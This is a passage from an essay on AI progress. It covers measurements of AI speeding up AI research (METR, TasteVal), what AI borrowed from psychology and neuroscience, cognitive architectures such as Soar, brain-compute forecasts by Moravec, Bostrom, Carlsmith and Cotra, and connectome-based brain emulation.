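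*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. METR's team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. On those numbers, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI's help.

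The estimated speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In a more controlled test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments, separately from how well they write code. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model, the model under test described an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, and the first model then planned the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one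 H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

They scored efficiency by comparing how much computing time the best expert and a model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, doubled only about every 15 months and showed no acceleration.

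The tasks suited the models partly because each had a quick, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

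None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result may reflect the tasks or the 40-hour limit as much as the models. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so they did not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

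## What AI took from psychology and neuroscience

Goertzel's list of advances included cognitive psychology and neuroscience, and Yudkowsky and colleagues also counted insights from neuroscience. Researchers have learned a great deal about minds and brains since the 1980s, but most of the findings that shaped today's AI date from before then. The designers who relied most on theories of the mind also did not build the leading systems.

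### Theories of the mind in the 1980s

The expert systems of the 1980s already had a psychological theory behind them. Around 1960 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. As Lake, Ullman and colleagues recount in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), it was both an AI program and a model of human problem solving, which Newell and Simon later tested in experiments. They went on to describe human thinking as if-then rules applied to the contents of a small working memory, which is also how the expert system R1 worked. But their theory explained little about how people acquire these rules, and acquiring rules was a problem that also held back expert systems.

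The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions that people often confused: what a system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. An adding machine, for example, computes sums. It might add digit by digit and carry, using either cogs or transistors. Anyone who understands the procedure can rebuild it from different parts. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review from DeepMind, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues advise AI designers to borrow the brain's goals and procedures and not to worry much about its physical details.

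The parallel distributed processing group, led by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, proposed that thinking arises from many simple, neuron-like units acting on one another, rather than from rules. One of their models, from 1986, learned to form the past tense of English verbs from examples. It behaved as if it were following the rule "add -ed", and for a time it overused the rule, as children do when they say "goed". Rumelhart's work on backpropagation was part of the same programme. Psychologists may have helped AI most by continuing to work on neural networks, which they thought were a good model of the mind, when most AI researchers ignored them.

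### From findings to algorithms

Some AI methods came from neuroscience. For others, the brain was only a loose inspiration, or researchers noticed a resemblance after the method existed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates neuroscience's role when it opens with the claim that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience".

Convolutional networks draw more on neuroscience than any other AI method does. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of the two types to recognize a shape even if it had moved slightly. Le Cun and colleagues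 kept the layered design and trained it with backpropagation. The visual cortex inspired the network's layout, but not its training method. Nor did it inspire the use of identical weights across an image, since the brain has no known way of copying the strength of a connection from one place to another.

Temporal-difference learning came from research on conditioning, although Samuel's draughts program had used a similar technique in 1959. If a dog has learned that a bell means food, and a light then starts coming on before the bell, the dog will begin to respond to the light, even if no food follows at this stage. A theory in which animals learn only from the food itself cannot explain this. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on the effect around 1981, and their method explains it by letting a program learn one prediction from a later one, so that the value of the bell passes back to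 the light.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and others found that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in roughly the same pattern as this method's learning signal, the prediction error. This signal is the reward, plus the new prediction of future reward, minus the old prediction. Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 shortly after a light. At first it expects nothing, so the signal is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. Once it has learned the connection, the light raises its prediction from 0 to 1, so the signal is 1 at the light and 1 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice does not come, the signal is 0 − 1 = −1. The match with dopamine gave AI researchers some reassurance about a method they already had. Zador and colleagues add that newer research finds dopamine signals more varied than a single prediction error.

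Experience replay is a more doubtful case. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored past moments of play and trained on them again in mixed order, which kept the training stable. Demis Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory "directly inspired" this. In these theories, the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during sleep or rest, so that the neocortex can learn from them gradually. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay, under that name, in 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in rats. Brain research may have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique, but it was not the original source. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus, so his account is well informed, but he also co-founded DeepMind and is not a neutral source.

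The transformer took very little from psychology. Psychologists use "attention" to mean selecting a few things to process because people cannot process everything. Some image-recognition networks of 2014 copied this fairly closely by taking a series of "glimpses" at parts of a picture. A transformer instead compares every word with every other word at once, rather than selecting a few. Its design solved an engineering problem, the fixed-size hidden state of recurrent networks. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, say that attention in the brain only "loosely inspired" transformers.

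They also concede that AI often borrows from findings that are decades old. This weakens the argument from better tools, because designers in 1985 could already have read about Hubel and Wiesel's cells and about conditioning. One newer finding did lead to a new method. Images of living brains show that learning enlarges some connections between neurons, and that the enlarged connections persist while the animal learns other tasks. In 2017 DeepMind researchers imitated this with elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. It helped networks learn several tasks in turn without forgetting the first. But as Zador and colleagues point out, most deployed AI models still do not learn from experience after training.

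### Designing a mind from a theory

The most direct way to use cognitive science is to build a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and processes that stays the same whatever the task. Programmers then supply it with knowledge. Soar, one of the two oldest architectures, dates from the early 1980s and continues Newell's work. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how it works.

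An ordinary expert system picks one matching rule and applies it. In Soar, all the matching rules fire together, and most of them only contribute to a decision, either by proposing an action or by rating one proposed action above another. The program acts if the ratings settle the choice. Otherwise it reaches an impasse and treats the choice as a new problem to solve.

For example, a robot has to stack three blocks that are on a table, with A on B and B on C. Its program has rules that propose moves but none for choosing between them, so putting A on B ties with putting B on C. To break the tie, the program simulates both moves. It finds that if A goes on B first, B is no longer free to move, so B must go on C first. The program then traces which facts led to this result and stores them as a new rule to reject any move that covers a block that still has to move. The next time, this rule applies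 immediately and prevents the tie. Soar's designers call this process chunking.

Soar could thus write some of its own rules, unlike ordinary expert systems. Its users have run it on more than 20 real robots. TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated pilots for military training from the 1990s, has over 8,000 rules and is one of the largest Soar systems built. A later system, Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English and can generalize from a single lesson.

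Laird rated Soar on 16 capabilities that a general agent should have, and gave it a full "yes" on only half of them. After 40 years of work, he wrote, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Soar has no large stock of common sense, and Rosie does not get far without close guidance from a person. Chunking speeds up reasoning that existing knowledge already makes possible, so a system that starts with little knowledge has little to build on. Soar therefore still faces the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Hu, Wang and colleagues, who combined Soar with a language model to recommend products, call Soar's knowledge acquisition "notoriously laborious".

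The main goal of ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson designed, is to model human behaviour (Laird, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022). How easily the program recalls a fact depends partly on ln(Σ *t*^−0.5), where each *t* is the number of seconds since one use of the fact. A fact used 100 and 400 seconds ago scores ln(0.1 + 0.05) = −1.9. A fact used only once, 25 seconds ago, scores ln(0.2) = −1.6, so the program recalls it more easily. This helps predict what people will forget, and researchers have used such models in tutoring software, but an AGI would not need to forget at the same rate as people.

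LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, is based on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialized processes in the brain compete, and the winner's information goes out to all the others. LIDA repeats such a competition several times a second. Its predecessor, IDA, negotiated by email with US Navy sailors about their next postings. LIDA has never had as many users as Soar or ACT-R.

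Goertzel's own design, OpenCog, keeps its knowledge in one large network of linked symbols. Several learning and reasoning programs work on this network together, which is meant to produce the cognitive synergy he thought earlier AI lacked. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) described a mostly new version, the latest in a line of systems that began with Webmind in the late 1990s. They still believed that no system centred on a large language model would reach human-level AGI. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET Foundation, announced Hyperon's first alpha release, an early version for developers to experiment with.

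The older projects also continue on a small scale. Soar's users held their 45th workshop in May 2025, and Soar's *Publications* page lists recent work on drones, underwater robots and using language models to write Soar rules. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) covers similar work for both architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) instead applies Soar's separate memories for facts, experiences and skills to software built around a language model, which supplies the broad knowledge that nobody managed to write into Soar.

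None of these architectures has come close to the leading AI systems of 2026. The optimists of the 2000s have a good case that AGI's prospects were improving. That case does not extend to their own designs, which had no good way to turn extra computing power and text into knowledge.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton thinks this outcome is typical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that can use more and more computation have been the most effective in AI by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, he says, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who relies on large-scale search or learning instead.

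Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical programs beat those with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs that used features people had designed. Sutton thinks researchers repeat the mistake of relying on human knowledge because of the length of research projects. Over a few years, computing power seems fixed, and adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing gets so much cheaper that the advantage of built-in knowledge disappears.

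Sutton borrowed an idea from psychology himself, but he objects to building the contents of minds, such as concepts of space or objects, into AI systems. He wants designers to build in only methods for discovering those contents. On this view, a rule for how animals learn is acceptable, but a hand-written collection of what people know, such as Cyc, is not.

The historical pattern Sutton describes is real, but he chose the four examples himself, and all of them are tasks with a clear measure of success. Extra computing power also helps only if a system's design can use it. Transformers, which researchers had to invent, gain more from additional compute than LSTM networks do. Sutton attributes the whole effect to the falling cost of computation, but recent growth in training compute has depended mostly on bigger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, built-in knowledge that saves computing could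 stay useful for longer. Language models fit his argument only partly. Nobody writes facts into them by hand, but they learn from human writing, and Sutton wanted agents that discover things for themselves rather than contain what people have already discovered. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers fits his advice better.

Some early AGI researchers held nearly the opposite view. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for the book that gave AGI its name, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He argued that the brain consists of many specialized parts that depend on one another, and that an AI would need the right set of parts too. This has turned out to be poor advice for designers, who got further with a fairly uniform network and a simple training task. Yudkowsky could still be right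 that a finished mind must be complicated inside, since training can produce structure that no designer planned.

### The case for studying brains and children

Hassabis and colleagues argue that the number of possible AI designs is vast and that very few of them would be intelligent. The brain is the only proof that an intelligent design exists, so it makes sense to look there for ideas. They also think that finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to invest more in that algorithm. Their case for looking to the brain is reasonable, but cheaper computing weakens it, because researchers who can test many designs have less need of guidance.

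Lake and colleagues described features of children's learning that the neural networks of the time lacked. Infants expect objects to be solid and to continue existing when out of sight, and understand that other people have goals. Children look for causes, combine familiar parts into new ideas, and get better at learning as they go. Lake and colleagues addressed these points to researchers who want machines to think like people, and said the points had little bearing on AI with other aims.

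Their main example is *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's program trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. An improved version reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, but it also needed far more practice than a person. Two of the article's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 20 minutes. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the program would need retraining.

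One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to the game with years of experience, while the program started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people never start from scratch. They accepted that networks might learn the necessary knowledge from earlier experience instead of having designers build it in. Pretraining on text has since given AI models a great deal of such experience. Lake and colleagues may therefore have been right about what was missing, even though developers supplied much of it in the way Sutton recommended.

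A newer test in the same spirit is ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The difference suggests that the model lost most of the points because it didn't retain its reasoning between steps, and that it could work out the rules of a new environment when it did. Psychological tests are most useful to developers when they separate possible causes of failure like this.

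In 2022, Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal would pass if its behaviour were indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam. They reasoned that perception and movement took over 500 million years to evolve, while abstract thought took very little time. They therefore expected that matching animals would be most of the work of building general AI, and that reaching human-level intelligence from there would be a smaller step. Developers have since made much faster progress on abstract thought than on physical skills. AI models now solve major open problems in mathematics, but according to Zador and colleagues in 2026, no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

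### Brain-inspired research in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 paper came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. It identifies three gaps that scaling is unlikely to close: AI handles the physical world badly, does not keep learning, and uses too much energy and data. For AGI in the sense of doing intellectual tasks, physical skill matters less than continual learning. A human researcher improves with each project, but a typical model's weights do not change while it works on one. Zador and colleagues regard longer inputs and document search as workarounds, because neither changes what the model has learned. They propose copying the brain's combination of fast and slow memory.

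That proposal is a research plan and does not show that following it would improve a leading model. Brain-inspired methods have helped with particular problems. For example, programs learn Atari games faster at first when they store individual successes and look them up later. The best evidence that brain-inspired designs save energy comes from chips such as Intel's Loihi 2, which compute only when a signal arrives, as neurons do. The savings are substantial when few units are active at once. But today's models keep most of their units busy and run on GPUs designed for that, so the chips need new algorithms before they can help much. Hooker calls this kind of disadvantage a hardware lottery.

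Other researchers compare AI with the brain mainly to understand the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a good model of a brain should match its behaviour and internal activity as closely as two individuals match each other. An AI system could fail this test and still do any intellectual task that a person can. Feather and colleagues say that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

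## The brain as a measure of hardware and as a design to copy

Some optimists took ideas from the brain and also used it to estimate how much computing power AI would need. They estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, extended the hardware trend to predict when a computer would match it, and expected the software to be ready by then or soon after. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power in this way. Other optimists wanted to map the brain's neurons and run a copy on a computer.

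### Estimates of the brain's speed

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying four numbers. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second and that each signal contains about 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because neurons often have to fire in large groups to stand out from the noise.

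The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

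Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step. Moravec scaled by volume, but in the same chapter he gives the retina 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11. Scaling by neuron count would give only 10^12. He later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec's figure is a thousandth of Bostrom's because Moravec assumed efficient programs that each imitate about a thousand neurons at once, whereas Bostrom allowed for simulating every neuron. Bostrom took the lower figure seriously. He argued that evolution has probably optimized edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought, so the cortex should have more redundancy to remove than the retina. But replacing a thousand neurons with a short program requires knowing what those neurons compute, and he conceded that researchers might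 learn this only after building a whole artificial brain.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. Two of his methods resemble Bostrom's and Moravec's. He also considered how much the brain could physically compute with its energy supply and, briefly, how much information its parts exchange. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His central figure is lower than Bostrom's partly because he put the average synapse at only 0.1 to 2 signals a second. At one signal a second, Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10^15.

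Carlsmith's numbers are amounts of computing power that would be enough given adequate memory and the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. A single H100 chip reaches 10^15 FLOP/s, but storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses would take the memory of at least 1,250 such chips.

### The forecasts and the machines

David Waltz, who worked on the Connection Machine, made the most careful of the early forecasts in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. He calculated that $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer, would buy five Connection Machines with about a four-millionth of the brain's processing power. If computers became a thousand times as powerful every ten years, the same money would buy processing power equal to the brain's by 2012. It would not buy enough memory until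 2017. The brain's 4 × 10^16 bytes would have cost $20 trillion in 1988, but memory prices were falling tenfold every five years, or a millionfold in thirty.

Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 calculations a second in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by about 2020.

The table compares these forecasts with the machines that appeared. It uses peak speeds and treats instructions, calculations and FLOP as equal, so the dates are approximate.

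| Forecast | Machine | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | supercomputer with 10^12 operations/s | late 1990s, given enough money | by 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | $10,000 computer with 10^13 | 2020–2030 | by 2017 |
| Waltz, 1988 | brain-level processing for $20 million | 2012 | about 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | fastest supercomputer at 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | fastest supercomputer at 10^17 | 2015–2024 | about 2016 |
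| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 computer with 10^14 | about 2030 | about 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2020 | not by 2026 |

Waltz measured speed in bits. If a 16-bit operation counts as 16 bits, his figure for the brain equals about 4,500 H100s. The same capacity in newer GB300 chips cost about $50 million in 2025, close to his $20 million adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil's $1,000, also adjusted for inflation, still buys nearly 70 times less computing than he expected.

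The forecasts predicted the speed of the fastest supercomputers well, but human-level AI did not arrive when those machines did. After IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, Bostrom added a note to his paper saying that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 addition, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

Moravec's estimate of the requirement also kept rising, from 10^12 in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. By the time a supercomputer reached his original figure, he had raised it a hundredfold. His predicted dates also moved later. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and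 in 1999 he predicted it for 2040. If a forecaster can revise the target this much, knowing the hardware trend precisely adds little to the forecast.

Moravec also misjudged how much people would spend on computers for AI. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial person when real people were plentiful, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. His own career made this a reasonable conclusion. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec recalls that AI researchers used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so they stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades despite better chips. Since then, companies have spent billions of dollars on machines for AI.

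### Where the software would come from

Moravec believed that computing power determined how fast AI progressed. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the computing power available to typical researchers. If so, Hanson said, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. This was a fair challenge to the idea that cheap computers mattered most, and concentrating computing in a few companies has since been very productive.

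Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. As "a wild guess", he said that researchers would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012 to imitate them. He looked to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, probably combined with learning from rewards. He did not expect backpropagation to suffice. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. It also needed a detailed error signal for every output, which he thought would rarely be available in the real world.

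Developers have since used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Text prediction supplies the error signals that he thought would be scarce. Neuroscientists still do not agree on how the brain learns.

Bostrom argued more successfully that a general AI would need little built-in structure. When researchers rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, it became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He inferred that much of the cortex is general-purpose and that the brain may use only two or three learning rules. Waltz had concluded the opposite from studies of infants, who seem to recognize objects before they could have learned to. He thought an intelligent machine would need its senses organized in advance. The success of fairly uniform networks supports Bostrom's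 view, at least for intellectual tasks.

Bostrom also argued that AI's past failures were no evidence against its future, because slow hardware had caused them and hardware would soon be fast enough. Slow hardware is a good explanation for the failures of neural networks but not for those of expert systems, which remained brittle on faster machines. Waltz was more cautious. He called hardware the easiest part and thought that understanding the mind, gathering knowledge and writing the software would take until "well beyond 2017". He warned that even then a machine with the right structure might need twenty years of education, and that it would probably take more than one attempt.

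### Training a mind takes more than running one

As Waltz's remark about education suggests, the simple forecasts leave out the computation needed for training. A computer fast enough to run a trained mind may be far too slow to train one, because training means running the system over and over on different examples. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

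Moravec predicted part of this in 1998. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process the training examples, and the makers to then copy the results into many robots. Developers now work in much the same way. One expensive training run produces a file of weights that any number of computers can use.

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made training the centre of a forecast. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train it as a product of three quantities:

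Training FLOP = F × H × D

- F is the compute that the model uses for each second of its own experience. Cotra's central figure was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than evolution's.
- H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well.
- D is the number of such trials that training requires. It grows with the number of parameters, which are the weights and other numbers set by training.

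She assumed that existing designs use about 30 FLOP per parameter per second when running at human speed, so a model using 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

Suppose, for simplicity, that training takes one trial per parameter. If each trial lasts one second, as in predicting the next few words, the total is 10^16 × 1 × 3 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If each trial lasts a year, as it might in learning to run a company, the total is about 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's medians for different horizons ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

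She also considered basing the estimate on the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Twenty years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2023 had already used about 10^25 FLOP, more than fifteen times as much. Cotra gave most of the weight to the larger figures from the formula because neural networks need far more examples than children do.

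### Cotra's assumptions in 2026

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that she was right about scaling and predicted the current boom, but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". In a passage in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he traces the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and he puts the true rate at 200 per cent. Her figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

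The difference is large because it compounds. If the biggest training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2023, they now use about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra's requirements assumed 2020 algorithms, so six years of better algorithms count as well. If algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year, today's biggest runs are equivalent to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At 200 per cent a year, which triples the value of compute annually, they are equivalent to nearly 10^30 FLOP, about a tenth of Cotra's lowest median.

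Faster progress would therefore fix much of Cotra's model, but it may not fix her use of the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this quantity was the hard thing to estimate and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It agrees with Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2021 that the amount of computing a brain does is very weak evidence of how much a differently designed system needs.

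Existing models support that objection. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, 300 times fewer than Cotra assumed, and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At two FLOP per weight and 50 tokens a second, it runs on about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is below Carlsmith's range, yet the model can write working software. Kimi K2 isn't an AGI, so it doesn't show that AGI could run on so little computing, but it does show that much useful intellectual work takes less than the brain was estimated to need.

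### Maps of brains

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a simulation that behaves as the brain does. If researchers copied every part that matters, they would not need to search for algorithms or understand how the brain thinks.

The scan would have to include a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into slices far thinner than a hair, photograph them with electron microscopes and trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice. Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge did this largely by hand for *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, and published the result in 1986. For the newer maps, artificial neural networks did most of the tracing and people corrected their mistakes.

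| Brain or tissue | Map published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 | about 520 million |
| Human, whole brain | — | about 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The mouse project, called MICrONS, produced about 1.6 petabytes of data (1.6 million gigabytes) from its cubic millimetre. A human brain has about 1.5 million times that volume, so scanning one at the same resolution would produce about 2.4 million petabytes. Researchers would also have to correct the tracing errors. Doing this for the fly's brain took about 30 person-years, and a human brain has more than 500,000 times as many neurons.

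### What a wiring map leaves out

Forty years after the worm's map, nobody can use it to simulate a worm that generally behaves like a real one. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not reliably how strongly they affect each other. It also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, which depends on the proteins in its membrane, or how connections change as the animal learns.

It also leaves out the chemicals that spread through tissue and alter many neurons at once. A circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's stomach can produce different rhythms with the same wiring, depending on which of these chemicals are present. Bostrom argued that such chemicals carry very little information compared with the synapses. He may be right about the quantity, since a few numbers might describe them, but a simulation with the wrong numbers could still behave quite differently from the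 brain.

Researchers have nevertheless got useful results from wiring alone. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole fly brain, treating all neurons as identical simple units and estimating the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and used AI training methods to find the missing connection strengths, training the network to detect movement. Many of its simulated neurons then responded as the real ones do.

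Larger simulations have had to be built without complete maps. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland set out in 2005 to build an accurate replica of a column of 10,000 neurons within two or three years. It published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team estimated the wiring from statistics about cell types and regions. Fugaku, a supercomputer with a peak speed of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

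On those figures, simulating a human brain in the same detail and in real time would take about 10^23 FLOP/s, or about 80 data centres the size of Colossus 2. Much simpler model neurons might be enough, as Bostrom assumed, but researchers do not yet know which details they can safely leave out. The mouse simulation reproduces electrical activity, but nobody has shown that it can do anything a mouse can do.

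### Scanning and understanding

Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve as fast as computing, which would let researchers work out the brain's methods during the 2020s and put them into machines. Drew McDermott, who had warned in 1984 of an AI winter, reviewed the argument in 2006. He objected that researchers might record every connection and still not know what the brain was computing, just as someone with a complete wiring diagram of a computer might not know what program it was running. In that case, they would understand a working copy no better than the original.

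Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He accepted that Kurzweil had not proved his case, but thought proof was too much to ask of any claim about future technology. A digital brain would be far easier to study than a living one, because researchers could pause it, copy it, alter one part and run it again. An accurate emulation would also be an AGI whether or not anyone understood it. Goertzel did not think AGI had to wait for an emulation, and planned to design a system on other principles and teach it language in a virtual world.

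Later evidence partly supports both McDermott and Goertzel. The worm's map is the best support for McDermott, since decades of study have not turned it into a full account of the worm's behaviour. The fly simulations support Goertzel on a small scale, because researchers used them to switch neurons on and off and find out what they do. Large language models are a less obvious test, because developers can read every weight and repeat any calculation, which is the kind of access Goertzel wanted for brains. Even with this access, developers still cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers. But they built and improved the models without that understanding, so McDermott's objection is a weaker reason to doubt the prospects for AGI than it seems.

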